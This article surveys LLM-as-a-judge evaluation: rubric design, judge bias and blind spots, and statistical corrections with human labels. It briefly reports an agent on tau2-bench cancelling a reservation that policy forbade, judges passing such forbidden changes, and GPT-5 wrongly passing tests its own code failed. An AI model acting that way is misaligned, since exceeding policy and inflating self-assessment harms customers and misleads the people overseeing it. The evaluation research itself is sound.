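More worryingly, the judge's verdict usually failed to change as it should have in two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, and the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

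The second test probably exaggerates the problem, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a reply that mentions no dose recommends neither the right dose nor the wrong one. The first test is stronger evidence, although the model that wrote the pairs was also small and may have made mistakes that the researchers' spot check missed. These results are a good reason not to use Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, but they don't show how a current model would do.

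A simpler version of the test is to send the judge an empty answer. When Gumus did this, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer on 14 of 30 questions, because it counted the empty answer as a refusal. After Gumus reworded the item to require an explicit refusal, the judge marked all 745 criteria in the benchmark as not met.

### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench is the best-known benchmark with criteria written by experts. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" earns 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" costs 8. A judge, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then:

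score = points from all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

If a reply earns 12 of the 20 available positive points but loses 8 for the warfarin penalty, it scores (12 − 8) / 20, or 20%.

OpenAI checked the judge against physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.681 for physicians measured against each other.

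GPT-4.1 therefore matches a physician about as well as another physician does, but that is a modest standard. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders. The comparison with physicians also leaves out the criteria written for individual conversations, which are the benchmark's main attraction. GPT-5's grading of its own answers on HealthBench showed that written criteria don't prevent self-preference either.

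Better wording might not reduce the physicians' disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that criteria requiring a value judgement produced more disagreement than factual ones, but the language of the criteria explained only about 1% of it. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

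Two judges can also score differently even when both pass the physician check. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used Gemma 4 31B as the judge, which scored 0.698 on the physician check, close to GPT-4.1. On the shared criteria, Gemma gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published, but on the criteria for individual conversations it was more lenient than GPT-4.1. No single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable, so the project compared models only when the same judge had graded them.

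### Whether the criteria or the answer key does the work

The strongest case for a detailed rubric is that it lets a cheap judge replace an expensive one. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges only 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same scores.

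Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, they agreed as well as before, with an intraclass correlation of 0.888 compared with 0.880. When Lin also removed the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points. Greater reasoning effort also began to help the judges, since they had to work out the answers themselves.

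The title therefore credits the rubric with an effect that came mostly from the answer key. The evidence is also limited, because only five of the twelve questions separated the answers well. On essays, the average scores for the six sets of answers stayed within 4 percentage points of each other, even with a 26-level rubric. No human graded any of the answers, so the results don't show whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

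Law exams are a harder test, because a good answer can reach a different conclusion from the official one. *SoK*, the review of legal grading, found that guidance written for the specific task brought judges closer to human graders than anything else did. When open models graded German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or rubric, their grades had almost no correlation with the human grades. When GPT-5 graded German exams, the grading scheme helped more than the sample solution, the reverse of Lin's result, and having both helped most. With both, its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law.

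These results may not conflict. A refund deadline has one right answer, so the judge needs little beyond the answer key. A legal argument can be right in several ways, so the judge also needs to know which steps earn credit. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

A judge can give a high score to an answer with a fatal error, even when it has a good key and good criteria. In a Polish study that the review describes, a judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The review recommends deciding in advance which errors cap the grade, as the shop did when it limited any reply with the wrong deadline to 2 out of 10. It also favours yes-or-no items because graders agree on them more often,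 though this is partly because such items leave out finer distinctions.

### Cheap and expensive judges make the same errors

Lin's judges agreed with each other, but that is weak evidence that they were right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared cheap and expensive judges on data with human grades. The cheap judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. The expensive judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five graded the same 5,003 combinations of output and criterion from seven benchmarks.

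The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Yet across setups, each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. On the HealthBench sample, Jev matched the physicians' majority verdict 77% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for the three language models.

The judges also tended to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong grades that Jev gave most confidently on multi-level scales. The language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies mostly repeated the errors, so passing uncertain cases from a cheap judge to a better one gained little accuracy.

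Some of these errors may be defensible grades. Where several people had graded each output, they had disagreed on 62 of the 72 outputs where Jev made confident errors. The rubric may also cause errors. For the multi-level scales, the judges read the researchers' own versions of the criteria, while the human graders had followed each benchmark's original instructions. On essays by English learners, people gave 36% of their grades at the top two levels, but Jev and the three language models each gave no more than about 4% of theirs at those levels. If the rubric leaves out a convention that the human graders followed, every judge that reads it can make the same mistake, and using a better model won't fix that.

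The Decider complicates that explanation because one version read the same criteria, yet matched the human grades on the essays 51% of the time, about as often as the human graders matched each other. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why. Rerunning the judges with the instructions the human graders had would settle the question, but the researchers have not yet done this.

### Criteria drift

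People who write a rubric may not know all their criteria until they see some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. In their study, nine people who build products with language models tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and then tests automatic graders against the user's own grades. They asked the participants to check the names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets.

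As they read, the participants added criteria when they saw failures they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

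This was a small study of one main task, but it suggests that rubrics fixed in advance can miss failures nobody has seen yet. The shop's four items don't cover invented returns addresses, for example, because nobody has yet seen a bot make one up. A reply could pass all four items and still lead the customer to send the headphones to the wrong place.

If the rubric is revised during grading, replies graded on Monday may no longer be comparable with those graded on Friday. In the proper-noun example, the two people may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. If the shop revises its rubric while reading only one bot's replies, the new items will cover that bot's failures better than its rival's.

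A sensible compromise is to develop the rubric on a sample of replies from both bots, then freeze it before grading new ones. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool that helps with the first step by comparing outputs with different scores to find the criteria that separate them. If a flaw appears later, *SoK* recommends issuing a new version of the rubric and regrading every answer on the changed criteria. Regrading is much cheaper with a model as judge than with human graders.

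Graders' standards can also shift between rounds even if the rubric stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) studied people who rated research ideas in two waves. To correct for the drift, the researchers measured how much each person's ratings of a set of control ideas had changed, and subtracted that amount from the person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. The shop could similarly mix some old replies into each new batch that its staff grade. If the old replies now get lower grades, the staff have become stricter, which alone could explain a fall in the new bot's score.

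## Errors a judge cannot detect

A judge may miss an error because it lacks the skill to recognize it or the evidence to check the answer, such as the shop's refund policy. A biased judge, by contrast, may have everything it needs for a correct verdict and still be swayed by a heading or a familiar phrase. Fixes for bias don't supply missing skill or evidence. Without the policy, a judge will probably pass the reply that gives 31 March in either position, with or without headings.

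Even a very capable judge can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose a second shop counts its 30 days from purchase, and both shops' bots tell the same customer that the last day is 31 March. The judge receives identical text for both, but the first shop's reply is wrong and the second's is right. If the judge passes this text with probability p, its error rate is p for the first shop and 1 − p for the second. These rates add up to 1, so if both kinds of shop are equally common, any judge will be wrong about this text half the time on average. A better judge may avoid errors that come only from a lack of skill, because in those cases the text contains the evidence needed for a correct verdict.

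### Fluent wrong answers

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2025) tests whether judges can tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones. One of its questions asks for the capacity of a communication channel whose total output power can't exceed 2, when the noise has a power of 1. Subtracting the noise leaves 1 for the signal, so the correct answer is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. Assigning the whole 2 to the signal gives the wrong answer, ½ log₂(1 + 2), or about 0.79 bits. Both answers use the right formula and correct arithmetic, so a judge that overlooks the word "output" in the question has no reason to reject the wrong one.

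To build the benchmark, the researchers took hard exam questions, logic puzzles, maths problems and programming problems that a program could grade. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept those it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. This produced 350 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge couldn't find the right one by recognising a better model's style. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a failure.

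GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt, and in 56.6% with a prompt that asked it to write its own answer first. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, reached 80.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for each order of the two answers would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o had some skill, although Tan and colleagues describe its 50.9% as no better than random guessing. It still had far too little skill to grade such answers.

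Models seem to have the most trouble detecting the kinds of error they make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when the answer pairs it judged were replaced with pairs it had written itself. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on the new pairs, from 56.6% to 53.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 52.3% to 45.2%. The new pairs were therefore harder in general, but that explains only part of Claude's drop.

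### Checking compared with solving

One objection is that a judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to check a solution. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the answers. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
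|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models judged solutions about as well as they solved problems, which counts against the objection. The maths results alone support the objection, but the coding results contradict it. A likely reason is that a maths solution shows its steps, so an error may be visible, while a judge that only reads code has to work out what the code would do with inputs it hasn't seen.

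The comparison between judging and solving is rough. A judge can guess between two answers, which raises its score, but it has to pick the right one with the answers shown in both orders, which lowers it. There were only 56 maths questions and 42 coding questions. Similar averages don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

A judge that can solve a problem can still misgrade answers to it, as GPT-4 did with maths answers in MT-Bench. Checking is more reliable when a program can do it, for example by running code or verifying each line of a formal proof.

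### How 2026 judges score on JudgeBench

The strongest judges have now nearly solved JudgeBench. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 92.0%. Other judges that teams might use did much worse. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.4%.

GPT-4o scored 66.7% in these tests, compared with a best result of 56.6% in the original study. The main reason is probably that Norman and colleagues counted one verdict per pair instead of requiring the same verdict in both orders. A fair measure of progress is therefore the rise from 66.7% to 96.4%.

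The best judges now find nearly all of these pairs easy, but the pairs contain the mistakes of a 2024 model, and newer models make subtler mistakes. For example, when GPT-5 judged its own code, it wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that the code failed. RewardBench 2, which asks a judge to pick the best of four answers, is also harder than JudgeBench for current models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 picked the preferred answer for 75 of 100 prompts, where guessing would get 25. The sample was small, the answers were shown in only one order, and some of the 25 misses may be defensible choices.

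### When a judge rejects the answer key

A reference answer can stop a judge from accepting many wrong answers, as the MT-Bench maths test showed, but only if the judge follows it. When Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones, the largest drop in accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

To test whether the judges had trouble with altered references in general, the researchers took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the official one and used the judge's answer as the reference. Accuracy was almost the same as with the official reference. This suggests that judges can follow an altered reference, but often don't follow one that contradicts their own answer.

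Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference, but models that reason before answering did better. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, Qwen3 30B lost 49 percentage points of accuracy, while its reasoning version lost 14. Asking ordinary models to think step by step, showing them examples and giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

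The shop can test its judge by giving it an invented 17-day policy and some replies that follow it and others that use 30 days. If the judge passes the 30-day replies, it is grading from memory instead of the policy.

### What a judge has to be shown

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied how missing evidence affects judges by giving them the same outputs with and without the material behind them. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

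The researchers, from the company Hosho, also tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its extra capability did not make up for the missing document.

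Missing evidence can make a judge too strict as well as too lenient. When the judge checked news summaries for errors without seeing the articles, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the articles, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences.

A reference answer can't always replace the source. On questions with one correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither. On the news summaries, a correct human-written summary did not help by itself, and adding it to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. There are many good ways to summarise an article, and the judge tended to flag true sentences that the reference summary had left out.

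This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that references help on tasks such as summarising. But their judges chose between two answers, so a penalty for extra material could fall on both, whereas the judge in the news test had to decide whether each sentence was wrong.

Giving a judge more text doesn't necessarily improve its judgments. In a test on question answering, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. When given a document from an unrelated question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per correct answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one.

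Some of these figures depend on a small model that classified whether an error reported by the judge matched one marked by people. Under a stricter rule that compared quoted text, having the source no longer helped the judge find more errors in answers based on retrieved passages. The results for the 1,100 claims don't have this problem. Having the source also barely helped with long documents, and it made the judge worse at finding errors in translations from English.

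A judge's failure to detect errors does more damage when a system acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise answers to prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using feedback from a judge that was given only the answers, they met 70%. When the models revised without feedback, the answers met 87%.

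A deployed judge would usually see the user's request, but it might not see the rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When the researchers hid only these kinds of rules from the judge, on a smaller set of answers, its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

### Customer-service agents that change a database

If the shop's bot can also issue refunds itself, a judge could read a friendly conversation and miss that the bot had refunded an order outside the 30-day refund window.

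*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied this kind of error with tau2-bench, in which AI agents talk to simulated customers and can read and change a database. In one airline task, the customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge marks the conversation as a pass.

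The benchmark's own scoring fails this episode because the database ends in the wrong state. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores its airline task the same way. The agent passes only if the database exactly matches the correct final state and the agent has told the customer every required fact. The benchmark also records a judge's verdict on policy compliance, but the verdict doesn't affect the score.

Im ran two agent models on 90 airline and retail tasks, with four safety set-ups and three repetitions, for 2,160 episodes in total. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, received the conversation and the agent's database calls but not the correct final state. It repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. A judge that passed every episode would have matched it on 53.4%. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.07. Of the 1,007 episodes that the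 benchmark scored as failures, the judge passed 929.

The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes. They confirmed 11 in which the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. Im compared the judges with a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task should change the database, then checks the log for a change.

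The table shows the results when judges had the full conversation. The middle column counts mistaken passes, and the last counts failures among the 55 episodes that the people considered fully correct.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
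| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The two GPT-4.1 models passed nearly every forbidden change even when they had the policy and the full record of what the agent did, so missing evidence can't fully explain these errors. They may have lacked the skill to apply the policy, or they may have been biased towards passing.

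GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also marked most of the correct episodes as failures. A difference in standards may partly explain this. The human raters counted an episode as compliant if its final state was allowed, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. A judge that applied the policy to every step would be stricter.

The rule scored perfectly on the 11 episodes because they were selected using the same condition it detects, a database change when the answer key expected none. Of all 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, the rule caught 24. In most of those it missed, a change was expected, but the agent got its content or timing wrong. For the shop, such a rule would catch a refund that should not have happened, but not a refund of the wrong amount.

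Eleven episodes are also very few, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 passes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The two people who labelled the episodes were Im, the study's only author, and a colleague. The judges were all OpenAI models, and the tasks covered only two kinds of customer service. The study is good evidence that a judge can miss a serious error while giving very stable verdicts, but it doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

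Evidence can also go missing by accident. One of Im's safety set-ups used a model to check each database change before it happened. To save space, the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950, so the checker couldn't confirm it and rejected a valid change five times. A team should therefore read the exact text its judge receives.

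### When to use a program, a log or an expert

The right check for an error depends on where the evidence is and who or what can interpret it. The table shows how this applies to the shop and a few other products.

| Property | Main check | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The refund deadline is correct | A program that calculates the date from the delivery record and the policy | A wrong delivery date in the record |
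| The bot changed only what it should have | The database log, compared with the expected change | Wrong amounts, if the check covers only whether a change happened |
| Code works | A program that runs it | Defects that the tests don't cover |
| A statement agrees with a document | A judge that sees the relevant passages | Exceptions in passages that the judge did not receive |
| Legal or medical advice is sound | An expert | Points on which experts disagree |
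| A reply is clear and polite | A judge that the shop has compared with its own staff | Replies on which the staff disagree |

An output that fails a program's check should normally count as a failure, even if a judge approves it. Wahi (2026) recommends this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to improve their scores. The judges in those systems gave too much credit for tidy code with helpful comments and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

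The program that runs a judge also needs testing. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the system replaced a judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ones had been, so the system selected the broken prompt as an improvement.

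Experts are most useful for errors that nobody has yet written a check for. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the Polish law exam study in which an LLM judge gave high marks to failing answers, lists the errors the exam committee found: judicial panels with the wrong members, missing signatures, misplaced reasoning and a citation of a legal provision that doesn't exist. A program could catch the missing signatures and the invented provision, but a lawyer would still need to check the reasoning. Likewise, if the shop's staff notice that the bot has invented a returns address, the shop can add a program that compares every address in a reply with the real one.

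## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A few hundred human grades can correct the average of thousands of judge verdicts, even when the cause of the judge's mistakes is unknown. Correcting for a suspected cause, such as answer length, is riskier. The length correction that did harm on SummEval also failed on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, where Xu and colleagues found that it cut the share of the top two answers recovered from 58% to 52%.

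Human labels correct the judge's overall score but leave its individual verdicts unchanged. The shop gets a better estimate of how many of its bot's replies are right, though its judge may still pass the reply with the wrong date.

### Judge bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define judge bias as a model's average judge score minus its true score. For pass-or-fail verdicts:

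judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Here b is the model's true score, p is the probability that the judge passes a good output, and q is the probability that it rejects a bad one. Passing bad outputs raises the measured score, and rejecting good ones lowers it.

Suppose 80% of the bot's replies are good, and the judge passes 95% of good replies and rejects 60% of bad ones. Out of 100 replies, it passes 76 of the 80 good ones and 8 of the 20 bad ones, so the bot scores 84%, a bias of 4 points. The judge grades 88 replies correctly, the 76 good ones it passes and the 12 bad ones it rejects.

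### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Prediction-powered inference estimates the bias on a small sample that both people and the judge have graded, then removes it from the judge's score on a much larger set. The shop could do this as follows:

1. Staff grade 200 randomly chosen replies and pass 164, or 82%.
2. The judge grades the same 200 and passes 174, or 87%. Its estimated bias is 5 points.
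3. The judge grades another 10,000 replies and passes 8,400, or 84%.
4. The shop subtracts the estimated bias from the larger score: 84 − 5 = 79%.

The true score is 80%. The staff's 82% was too high because the sample happened to contain more good replies than usual. The judge's verdicts suggest this, since the judge passed 87% of the sample but only 84% of the other replies.

A tuned version of the method decides how much weight to give that hint:

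estimate = human score + w × (judge's score on the other replies − judge's score on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the 79% above, while setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance of the human and judge grades, divided by the variance of the judge's grades and by (1 + n/N), where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of extra verdicts. For this judge the best weight is about 0.64, so the estimate is 82 + 0.64 × (84 − 87), or about 80.1%.

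That sample was a convenient one, and the average gain is more modest. With unlimited judge verdicts, the tuned method multiplies the value of each human label by:

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge grades. In the example, 76% of replies pass with both graders, so the covariance is 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.088. The variances are 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 for the human grades and 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344 for the judge's. This gives ρ² = 0.088² / (0.16 × 0.1344), or about 0.36, and a gain of about 1.56. With the judge's grades added, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as about 312 human labels would alone.

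An extra 10,000 verdicts provide nearly all of this gain, reducing the 95% margin of error from about 5.5 points to 4.5. To reach a margin of 2 points, the shop would need about 1,540 human labels without the judge and 980 with it, no matter how many verdicts it bought.

### What high agreement leaves open

The judge's 88% agreement says little about its bias. If all its errors were false passes, it would report 92% for a bot whose true score is 80%. If all were rejections of good replies, it would report 68%. Dorner and colleagues prove the general rule that an agreement of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. (The upward case requires b to be at most r, and the downward case requires 1 − b to be at most r.)

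A judge could overrate one bot and underrate another. If the shop knew only that its judge had 88% agreement on each bot, it could be sure of their order only if their true scores differed by more than 24 points. Separating models 2 points apart would take 99% agreement. These figures assume the worst case, and errors that fall evenly on all models affect rankings much less. In one simulation, a judge had the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it ranked models almost perfectly.

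High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. When 90% of a bot's replies are good, a judge that passes 90% of replies at random agrees with human labels 82% of the time and has no bias, but its verdicts can't improve the estimate of how many replies are good.

### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and a judge marks each answer as correct if it matches the judge's own answer. The judge gets 70 questions right. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 plus 20 more.

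On the 30 questions that the judge gets wrong, it rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one. Model A therefore scores 70 + 20 = 90 instead of its true 80, and Model B scores 70 + 10 = 80 instead of its true 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses when there are two possible answers and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does.

Real models overlap less neatly. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When the researchers used its answers to grade ten leading models on that test, the ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

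### Why the saving is at most half

The main theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* applies when:

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

If the judge agrees with the correct grade at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2. This means that no unbiased method can save more than half the human labels, however many judge verdicts it uses. The proof assumes pass-or-fail grades and a random sample of human labels.

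The worked example does not meet the theorem's condition, because the judge's 88% agreement is higher than the bot's 80%. The theorem would therefore allow a larger gain, but the gain is still only 1.56. The table shows the results for other bots if the judge's two error rates stay the same.

| Bot's true score | Judge's score | Agreement | What 200 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 305 |
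| 80% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 312 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 282 |
| 95% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 250 |

Only the last row meets the theorem's condition. As the bot's share of good replies rises from 80% to 95%, agreement rises but the judge becomes less useful. When only 5% of replies are bad, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good replies rejects almost as many good replies as there are bad ones.

The gains on real benchmarks were also small. On MMLU, they stayed below 2, many of them far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, they came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. These figures assume unlimited judge verdicts, and the MT-Bench analysis leaves out ties.

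The researchers used each MMLU judge's own answers as the key, so the judges never read the answers they graded. A judge might do better if it can check an answer more easily than produce one, and Dorner and colleagues name this as a way around the limit. A judge that passed 99% of good replies and rejected 95% of bad ones would raise the gain for the 80% bot to about 9. The strongest judges of 2026 may reach those rates on easy tasks, but the models they grade have improved too.

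Asking the judge for a probability instead of a pass or fail also helps a little. With Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities, the gain on MMLU was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, and below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Correcting from the judge's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical screening in 1978, uses the judge's two error rates directly:

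true score = (judge's score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

In the example, this is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this method because it still works when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose the shop improves its bot until 95% of replies are good, and the judge now rates 92.25% as good. Subtracting the old bias of 4 points would give 88.25%, while the formula gives 0.5225 / 0.55 = 95%. The formula requires the judge's error rates to be the same for the new bot.

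The formula loses precision because dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in the estimated rates. With unlimited judge verdicts and 200 randomly chosen human labels, it is only as precise as about 113 human labels on their own, so the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using the 200 labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this formula. They also show that the tuned version is as precise as possible for pass-or-fail grades.

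Better judges have not yet made the older correction reliably worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested it with seven judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. It did not beat using human labels alone with any of them, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the correction worthwhile, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the judge.

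In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had each of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, check the other seven's answers. The correction reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but the correction would still have needed four times as many human labels as direct grading.

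These results apply only to the Rogan–Gladen formula. Tuned prediction-powered inference should do at least as well as using the human labels alone, if there are enough labels to estimate the weight it gives the judge's verdicts. The count of 6 is generous, because the comparison assumes that the judge's verdicts cost nothing and that its errors are measured on an ideal mix of good and bad outputs.

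Choi and colleagues also reduced the number of labels needed without using a judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for simple random sampling, which would need roughly a quarter more labels to match it. The method helped even though the stated confidence was often wrong.

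### Tests that allow for judge error

A shop may only need evidence that its bot fails less often than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

Suppose the shop wants to show that fewer than 25% of replies are bad. If exactly 25% were bad, the judge would reject 60% of the bad replies and 5% of the good ones, or 18.75% of all replies. It rejects only 16%, which suggests that fewer than 25% are bad if those rates are accurate. But suppose the 60% is an estimate from only 40 bad replies, in a sample of 200 graded by staff.

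To keep the risk of wrongly approving a bot at about 5%, the test lowers the cut-off to 14.9%, so the bot doesn't pass. This figure assumes 10,000 verdicts and estimated error rates that happen to match the true ones. If the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 18.1% and the bot would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

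By the paper's formula, a test on the 200 human labels alone would be more likely to approve this bot than the test that uses the judge. Prediction-powered tests also usually had more power than that test in the paper's experiments. Its advantage is that it shows how good a judge has to be before using the judge helps.

The test assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the human-graded sample and the larger set, and that the human labels are correct. The 5% is approximate, especially when the sample contains few failures. The shop must also choose its judge on separate data, because picking the one that does best on the 200 labels would understate its error rates.

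### Estimates that bound the judge's errors

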